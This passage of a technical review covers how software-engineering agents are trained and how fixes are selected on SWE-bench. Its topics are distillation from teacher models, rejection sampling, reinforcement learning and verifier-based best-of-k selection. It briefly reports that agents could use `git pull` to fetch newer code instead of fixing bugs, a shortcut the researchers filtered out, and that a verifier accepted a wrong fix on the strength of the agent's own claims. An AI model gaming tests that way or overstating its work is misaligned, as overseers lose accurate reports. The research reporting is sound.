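Fu and colleagues' comparison of datasets helps separate these changes from the effect of the new environments. Their 32B model scored 51.4% in OpenHands when trained on the older SWE-rebench tasks with the same teacher, base model and limits. That is 13 points above Skywork-SWE in the same scaffold. Switching to the OpenSWE tasks added another eight. Both SWE-rebench and Skywork-SWE consist of real changes from thousands of Python repositories, so most of the 13 points probably come from the training recipe.

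The base model is an unlikely explanation, because in Fu and colleagues' list of results, SWE-Master reaches 57.8% with the same code model that Zeng and colleagues used. Longer attempts probably explain only a little. When Zeng and colleagues raised their trained model's turn limit from 10 to 100, its score rose from 28.2% to 38.0%, but the last 25 turns added only one point. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports that several agents gained at most two points from a context longer than 32,000 tokens.

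These tests changed the limits only after training, but a short context during training could do more harm. Zeng and colleagues note that trajectories of more than 50 turns may not fit into 32,000 tokens, so their model may have been trained on few complete long trajectories.

### What the teacher contributes

The teacher is the other main candidate, and the Skywork-SWE teachers were weak by later standards. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 20% of the training tasks it attempted. Versions of DeepSeek-V3 solved 12% to 17% of theirs and supplied 37% of the successful trajectories. In OpenHands, the trained model resolved 38.0% of Verified, compared with 38.8% for the newer DeepSeek-V3 and 32.4% for the older one. A student can outperform its teacher because tests filter out the teacher's failed trajectories before training. SWE-smith's model, however, remained 18 points behind its teacher,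 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when both used the same scaffold.

A better teacher also produces more successful trajectories from the same number of attempts, including some from tasks that a weaker teacher would never solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 36% of its attempts on SWE-smith tasks, while Liang and colleagues' newer teachers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, succeeded in 72.6% of theirs. The tasks differ, so these rates can't be used to rank the teachers.

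Liang and colleagues tested whether SWE-Next's advantage over R2E-Gym came from its teacher models or its tasks. For each dataset, they trained a 7B model on 400 trajectories generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The SWE-Next model scored 8.2% on Verified and the R2E-Gym model 7.8%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. With the full datasets and different teachers, SWE-Next led by three points, according to their figures. They conclude that a stronger teacher does not explain SWE-Next's advantage, but the results fit at least as well with the view that the newer teachers produced most of it.

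The content of the trajectories also matters. Jain and colleagues' 32B model scored 34.4% when trained on the teacher's reasoning and commands, and 30.4% when trained on the commands alone. Including the reasoning therefore added 4 points, almost as much as two doublings of the data at 2.2 points per doubling. Fu and colleagues excluded from the training signal any steps that led to errors. They also removed every trajectory that used `git pull`, because an agent could use this command to download newer code instead of fixing the bug.

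### Learning from one's own rollouts

The developers of the strongest model have no stronger model to use as a teacher, so they need a way for theirs to learn from its own attempts.

Pan and colleagues' first attempt to improve their agent with its own successful trajectories made it worse. They took the 32B model trained on the 491 teacher trajectories and ran it six times on each SWE-Gym task. About 6% of the attempts succeeded, giving 868 new trajectories. They then trained the original base model on the old and new trajectories together, nearly tripling the number of trajectories. This model scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 15.3% for the one trained on the teacher's trajectories alone. The drop is about two and a half standard errors, so the choice of test tasks is unlikely to explain it, although a bad training run might.

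Easy tasks can dominate self-generated training data too, so Pan and colleagues limited their share in a second experiment, with Moatless Tools. They sampled 30 attempts per task but kept at most two successes from each task, preferring those with the fewest turns. Training on this capped set was faster and gave slightly better results than training on the full set, while a lower cap left too little data. After two rounds, a 7B model rose from 7.0% to 10.0% on Lite, but the 32B model solved only two more of the 300 tasks, with both gains in the first round.

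Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues at Nebius, a cloud-computing company, had more success with a 72B Qwen model in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They ran the untrained model ten times on each of 7,249 SWE-rebench tasks, kept the 6,548 successes and trained the model on them once. Its score on Verified rose from 11.4% to 20.5%. The untrained model often wrote commands in the wrong format. Training excluded turns with such errors, so the model could learn to use the tools reliably from its own successes. Pan and colleagues' model had already learned this from its teachers, which may be why it had less to gain.

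### Reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling discards failures, so the model never learns what to avoid. SWE-smith's 32B model, for example, repeated the same kind of command at least ten times in a row in more than a quarter of its trajectories, compared with less than 4% for its teacher. Runs with such repetition failed 89% of the time.

Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. Golubev and colleagues repeat the following cycle:

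1. The current model makes ten attempts at each of a batch of tasks.
2. The tests give each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, with a deduction for taking too many steps.
3. Each reward is compared with the average for the same task: A = (reward − mean) / standard deviation.
4. An update makes the model's actions more likely in attempts with a positive A and less likely in those with a negative A.
5. The updated model makes the next set of attempts.

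Suppose two of ten attempts succeed and none is too long. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success has A = 2 and each failure has A = −0.5. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. This is a direct reason to avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard in reinforcement learning.

This method raised the Nebius agent from 20.5% to 35.7% on Verified, after which progress slowed. A second stage doubled the context length and the maximum number of turns, and removed tasks that the model had usually solved or never solved. The score rose to 39.0%, though part of that gain may come from evaluating the final model with a longer context than the earlier one. On fresh SWE-rebench tasks, the second stage made little difference, with scores going from 36.5% to 35.0% on the May set and from 31.2% to 31.7%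 on the June set. The first stage had added 14 and 10 points on those sets, so its benefit extended beyond Verified.

DeepSWE, a collaboration between Together AI and the Agentica project, used reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first. It started with Qwen3-32B, a newer model that already scored 23%, and trained it on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks. After 200 steps, which took six days on 64 GPUs, the model scored 42.2%, averaged over 16 runs. The developers also tried reinforcement learning on models already fine-tuned on Claude's trajectories, but these did not improve in 100 steps. Other fine-tuned models do seem to benefit. In Fu and colleagues' list, reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned SWE-Master from 57.8% to 61.4% in 2026.

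The choice of tasks mattered too. Together AI reports limited gains from SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, where the model often failed every attempt at a task. During training, DeepSWE's developers ignored attempts that ran out of time or context, and found that this helped prevent a collapse in performance. Golubev and colleagues warn, however, that many such attempts are loops, and that a model never penalised for looping may do it more often.

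A training step in these experiments is not comparable to a trajectory in the earlier curves. Each DeepSWE step used 64 tasks with eight attempts each, so 200 steps produced 102,400 new rollouts, both successes and failures. Doubling the steps would add more new rollouts, generated by the model as it changes during training. In OpenSWE's fine-tuning, 200 steps process 25,600 trajectories, or about two passes through the same 13,000, so doubling the steps adds more passes through the same set.

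The reinforcement-learning results also don't show the shape of the trend. Neither group trained separate models on different numbers of tasks. Golubev and colleagues plotted the score over more than 100 cycles, but they measured it on only 50 tasks, which gives a standard error of about seven points.

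## Rollouts at test time: making many attempts and choosing one

A trained agent can solve more tasks without further training if it attempts each one several times. Coverage is the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage often rises log-linearly with the number of attempts, including on SWE-bench, according to the summary in the same group's later paper, *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025).

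### Why coverage rises, and why it is only a ceiling

We would expect a log-linear rise if tasks vary widely in difficulty. An agent that solves a task in a fraction p of its attempts needs about 1/p attempts to succeed once. With k attempts, it solves most tasks whose p is well above 1/k and few whose p is far below. Going from 8 to 16 attempts mainly adds tasks with p between 1/8 and 1/16, and going from 16 to 32 mainly adds those between 1/16 and 1/32. If each of these bands holds about the same number of tasks, each doubling of attempts adds about the same number of points to coverage. If every task had the same p, coverage would rise quickly and then flatten.

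SWE-Gym's 32B agent fits the first description. Pan and colleagues report that its coverage rises from 20.6% with one attempt to 37.8% with 8 and 42.8% with 16. That is an average of 5.7 points per doubling over the first three doublings and 5.0 points over the fourth.

But coverage is only an upper bound on the final score, since a verifier still has to pick a correct fix without the hidden tests. Adding attempts can't lower coverage, but it can lower the score after selection, because each extra attempt may produce a wrong fix that the verifier ranks above a correct one.

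### A model that reads the trajectory

To choose among attempts, Pan and colleagues trained a second copy of the 32B Qwen model as a verifier. It reads a whole trajectory and answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent resolved the issue. The training set had 1,318 successful trajectories and as many failures, some from the teacher models and some from the trained agent itself. The score is

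r = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)),

where P is the probability that the verifier assigns to each answer. If it gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, the score is 0.75. The system submits the fix from the trajectory with the highest score.

With this verifier, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.6% with one attempt to 29.8% with 8 and 32.0% with 16. Pan and colleagues call the trend roughly log-linear, although the last doubling added 2.2 points, compared with an average of 3.1 for the earlier ones. The smoothness of the curve is weak evidence for this trend, because each point averages over random subsets of the same pool of attempts. Their fit also leaves out the first attempt, which, unlike the others, they generated without random sampling.

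Results depended a good deal on the verifier's training data. A verifier trained only on the teachers' trajectories levelled off at around 22%, barely better than a single attempt, while one trained on a mixture of teacher and agent trajectories reached 27% with eight attempts. The main result of 29.8% came from training with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. The verifier's size also made a difference in the Moatless Tools scaffold, where a 7B verifier stopped helping after four attempts but a 32B verifier was still improving results at eight. By then it had raised the 32B agent from 19.7% to 26.3% on SWE-bench Lite.

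### Tests, a learned score, and both together

A verifier can run the candidate fixes instead of reading about them. Jain and colleagues built both kinds for their R2E-Gym agent and compared them on the same 26 attempts per task, which had a coverage of 64.4%.

The execution-based verifier uses a 32B testing agent, trained to explore the codebase and write a script of ten tests for the issue. The verifier first drops any fix that passes fewer of the project's existing tests than the best candidate, then ranks the rest by how many generated tests they pass. The other verifier is a 14B model that gives a YES-or-NO score, as in SWE-Gym. Used alone, the execution-based verifier reached 43.7% and the 14B model reached 42.8%, and both stopped improving well before the 26th attempt.

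The generated tests stop improving the choice of fix because most of them don't separate good fixes from bad ones. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the best correct fix and the best incorrect one. Many tests pass even on the original code, so they don't reproduce the bug. Others fail even on the human fix, usually because the test itself crashes. For a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests are "toxic", meaning they pass a wrong fix and fail a correct one.

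The learned verifier can always tell two candidates apart because its scores are continuous, but it relies heavily on the agent's own commentary. When Jain and colleagues trained a verifier on the final code change alone, its result dropped from 42.8% to 37.6%, even though only the code change determines whether the fix is correct. This drop does not prove a fault, since trajectories also contain test output, which is legitimate evidence. In a more worrying SymPy example, the verifier accepted a wrong fix and gave the most attention weight to the agent's statements that the fix worked.

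Jain and colleagues combine the two as follows:

1. Keep only the n candidates with the highest learned scores.
2. Among these, drop any that pass fewer of the project's existing tests than the best one.
3. For each remaining candidate, add the number of generated tests it passes to its learned score, and choose the highest total.

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so in the last step it mostly breaks ties. Suppose n is 2, there are ten generated tests, and all three candidates do equally well on the existing tests:

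| Candidate | Learned score | Generated tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 6 | 6.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 8 | 8.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 9 | excluded |

The rule picks B. The learned score alone would have picked A, and the tests alone would have picked C, which may have passed nine tests only because some were toxic. If A had also passed eight tests, it would have beaten B by 8.90 to 8.70.

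This hybrid reached 51.0% with 26 attempts, about the same as a single attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's teacher, which scored between 49.0% and 53.0% depending on the scaffold. More than half of the improvement over the learned score came from tests that the projects already had, since adding only those raised the score to 47.4%. Replacing the testing agent's tests with ones from Agentless, an earlier system with a fixed sequence of steps, lowered the hybrid's score to 48.8%. Skipping the first step of the rule lowered it to 49.8%, a difference of only six tasks that could easily be chance.

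The results may overstate how well generated tests would work on a private codebase. The testing agent always receives sample code for setting up a test in Django, the project with the most tasks in SWE-bench, and a private codebase would have no such ready-made sample. Jain and colleagues estimate that the sample improves test generation for about 2% of tasks.

### CodeMonkeys: a system built for many attempts

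Both agents above were designed to make one attempt and then run repeatedly. Ehrlich and colleagues instead designed CodeMonkeys around repetition. They trained no model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a proprietary model, does nearly all the work, so the results don't show what an open model could do in the same system. For each issue, the system works in four stages:

1. A cheaper open model reads every Python file outside the test directories and flags the relevant ones. Claude ranks these, and the top files, up to 128,000 tokens, become the shared context for all attempts. For 92.6% of the issues, this context includes every file that the human fix edits.
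2. In each of ten parallel attempts, Claude writes a script that should fail while the bug exists, runs it and revises it, for up to eight iterations.
3. Claude then writes a fix, runs the script on the code with and without it, and revises the fix or the script, again for up to eight iterations.
4. The system runs all ten scripts on all ten fixes and keeps the three fixes that pass the most. Claude writes further tests to distinguish these three, looks at the results and chooses one.

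At least one of the ten fixes was correct for 69.8% of the Verified issues. A random choice among them would have scored 45.8%, and the selector scored 57.4%. Filtering by tests was important here too. Claude did worse than a simple vote by the test scripts when it chose among all ten fixes just by reading them, but better when it chose among the top three.

The whole run cost about $2,300 in model fees and computing, or $4.58 per issue. Writing and revising fixes accounted for 60% of the cost, the test scripts 19%, the file scan 15% and the final selection 6%. The scan is affordable because all the attempts share it; repeating it for each one would have made it the most expensive stage.

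These figures also allow a rough estimate of what the extra attempts cost. The shared context cost $354 and each round of 500 attempts about $181, so a single attempt per issue would have cost about $535 in total and resolved 229 issues on average. The true cost of a single attempt per issue would be somewhat higher, because parallel attempts save money by reusing cached text. The other nine attempts and the selection cost about $1,760 and resolved another 58 issues, or $30 for each additional issue, compared with $2.30 per resolved issue for the single attempts.

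On a random subset of 100 issues, DeepSeek-V3 scored six points lower than Claude when the test scripts chose the fix, but it cost less than a tenth as much per token. The gap is uncertain with so few issues, but making many attempts with a cheaper model could be good value if a verifier can choose well among them.

### Longer attempts or more of them

A fixed budget can be spent on more iterations within each attempt (serial compute) or on more separate attempts (parallel compute). Ehrlich and colleagues varied both and found that the first few iterations helped a lot. After that, combinations with similar total costs had similar coverage, regardless of how they split the budget between iterations and attempts.

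Ten short attempts and one long attempt can have equal coverage but different final scores. With ten short attempts, the system has to choose among the fixes and will sometimes choose wrongly, while one long attempt yields a single fix. But the model can end a long attempt early by accepting a wrong fix. Raising the iteration limit doesn't help in that case, whereas a new attempt at least starts fresh.

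The Skywork-SWE agent allows a similar comparison. Raising its turn limit from 10 to 100 added about ten points, as described earlier, and nearly half of that came from the first 15 extra turns. Zeng and colleagues then kept the limit at 100 and made eight attempts per task, which raised the score from 38.0% to 47.0%. This gain was about as large as the first, and it came when longer attempts had nearly stopped helping. That suggests raising the turn limit until extra turns add little, and only then making more attempts.

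### How much of the gap selection closes

The share of the gap between one attempt and coverage that a verifier closes is

(best@k − baseline) / (pass@k − baseline).

| System | Attempts | Baseline (%) | After selection (%) | Coverage (%) | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 16 | 20.6 | 32.0 | 42.8 | 51% |
| R2E-Gym, tests only | 26 | 34.4 | 43.7 | 64.4 | 31% |
| R2E-Gym, learned score only | 26 | 34.4 | 42.8 | 64.4 | 28% |
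| R2E-Gym, hybrid | 26 | 34.4 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 55% |
| CodeMonkeys | 10 | 45.8 | 57.4 | 69.8 | 48% |

The CodeMonkeys baseline is the average over its ten candidates, while the SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym baselines are each one separate attempt made without random sampling. If random sampling makes an average attempt a little worse, the verifiers in SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym closed slightly more of the gap than the table shows.

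In all three main results, selection closes about half of the gap between a random choice and coverage. This doesn't establish a general rule, because the systems use different numbers of attempts and different methods, and a further experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues found a much smaller share. They pooled CodeMonkeys' chosen fixes with those of the four systems then at the top of the Verified leaderboard. These five candidates per issue had a coverage of 80.8%, well above that of ten attempts by CodeMonkeys alone, so different systems evidently solve different tasks. The selector reached 66.2%, which was 3.4 points above the best single system but closed only 27% of the gap between a random choice, at 60.9%, and coverage. Each system had already filtered out its own weaker attempts, so the remaining wrong fixes were probably harder to spot.

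### Whether stronger agents still gain

Skywork-SWE gains three points each time the number of attempts doubles, up to eight attempts. This is almost the same as SWE-Gym's gain over the same range, even though Skywork-SWE started 17 points higher. Skywork-SWE used a verifier from the OpenHands project.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger agents in *SWE-RM*. Their verifier, also called SWE-RM, gives the same kind of YES-or-NO score as SWE-Gym's, but they trained it on about 100,000 trajectories and it can read up to 256,000 tokens. They compared it with older verifiers on three agents, including two from Alibaba's Qwen team, with 32 attempts per task. The table shows resolve rates on Verified in percent.

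| Verifier | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 37.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| Agentless (tests) | 42.4 | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| SWE-Gym (learned) | 41.6 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE (tests) | 44.2 | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| DeepSWE (learned) | 44.6 | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM (learned) | 48.8 | 62.0 | 74.6 |

The four older verifiers raise the weakest agent's score by four to seven points. For the strongest agent, three of them each give a lower score when choosing among 32 attempts than the agent gets from a single attempt, but SWE-RM raises its score by 7.6 points.

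Much of the difference probably comes from the length of the trajectories. When Shum and colleagues limited a verifier to 32,000 tokens, the same limit as SWE-Gym's verifier, it could score only 12.5% of the trajectories and reached 67.4%. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them and reached 74.4%. But length can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSWE's learned verifier accepts 76,000 tokens, enough for most trajectories, and still did not help the strongest agent.

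Another likely cause is the amount of training data, as SWE-Gym's verifier was trained on only 2,636 trajectories. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes chose worse attempts as the number of attempts grew. Performance improved with up to 25,000 trajectories, but going to 100,000 added little.

SWE-RM might also have had an unfair advantage, because its training set includes trajectories from both Qwen agents. This seems to matter little, since verifiers trained only on Claude's trajectories came within half a point of verifiers trained only on the agents' own trajectories. Pan and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because their teacher-only training set was so small.

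The comparison omits an important competitor, a hybrid that combines tests with a learned score. Jain and colleagues' main finding was that the two work much better together, and DeepSWE's developers used such a hybrid to raise their agent from 42.2% to 59.0%. Shum and colleagues tested the two parts only separately. Their table shows that SWE-RM is the best of these learned verifiers, but it doesn't show whether SWE-RM would beat a hybrid on strong agents or whether adding tests to SWE-RM would help.

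Selection with SWE-RM raised the scores of two Qwen agents, Flash by 10.4 points and Max by 7.6, but Max had fewer failures to remove. Selection removed 21% of Flash's failures and 23% of Max's, compared with 18% of OpenHands-LM's. By this measure, the stronger agents gained at least as much as the weaker one.

This can't continue if the strongest agents succeed or fail on the same tasks every time. On the 57 fresh SWE-rebench tasks described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 65.3% and solved 40 tasks at least once in five attempts. A perfect verifier could therefore have raised its average by only five points, compared with 13 for the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2. On Verified, where Claude Opus 5 averages 96.0%, perfect selection could add at most four points.

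A good verifier can also improve the agent itself, which avoids running 32 attempts per task. Shum and colleagues used SWE-RM's score together with test results as the reward in reinforcement learning. The agent resolved 54.8% of Verified in one attempt, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on test results alone. The difference is 15 tasks, and chance is hard to rule out without repeated training runs.

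A verifier's skill at choosing the best attempt was a poor guide to whether it worked as a reward for reinforcement learning. Selecting attempts with two early versions added 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The verifier that gave smooth training ranked attempts better overall, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the other. Its scores were also closer to the true success rates. These differences matter in reinforcement learning because every score affects the model, while selection depends only on which attempt scores highest.
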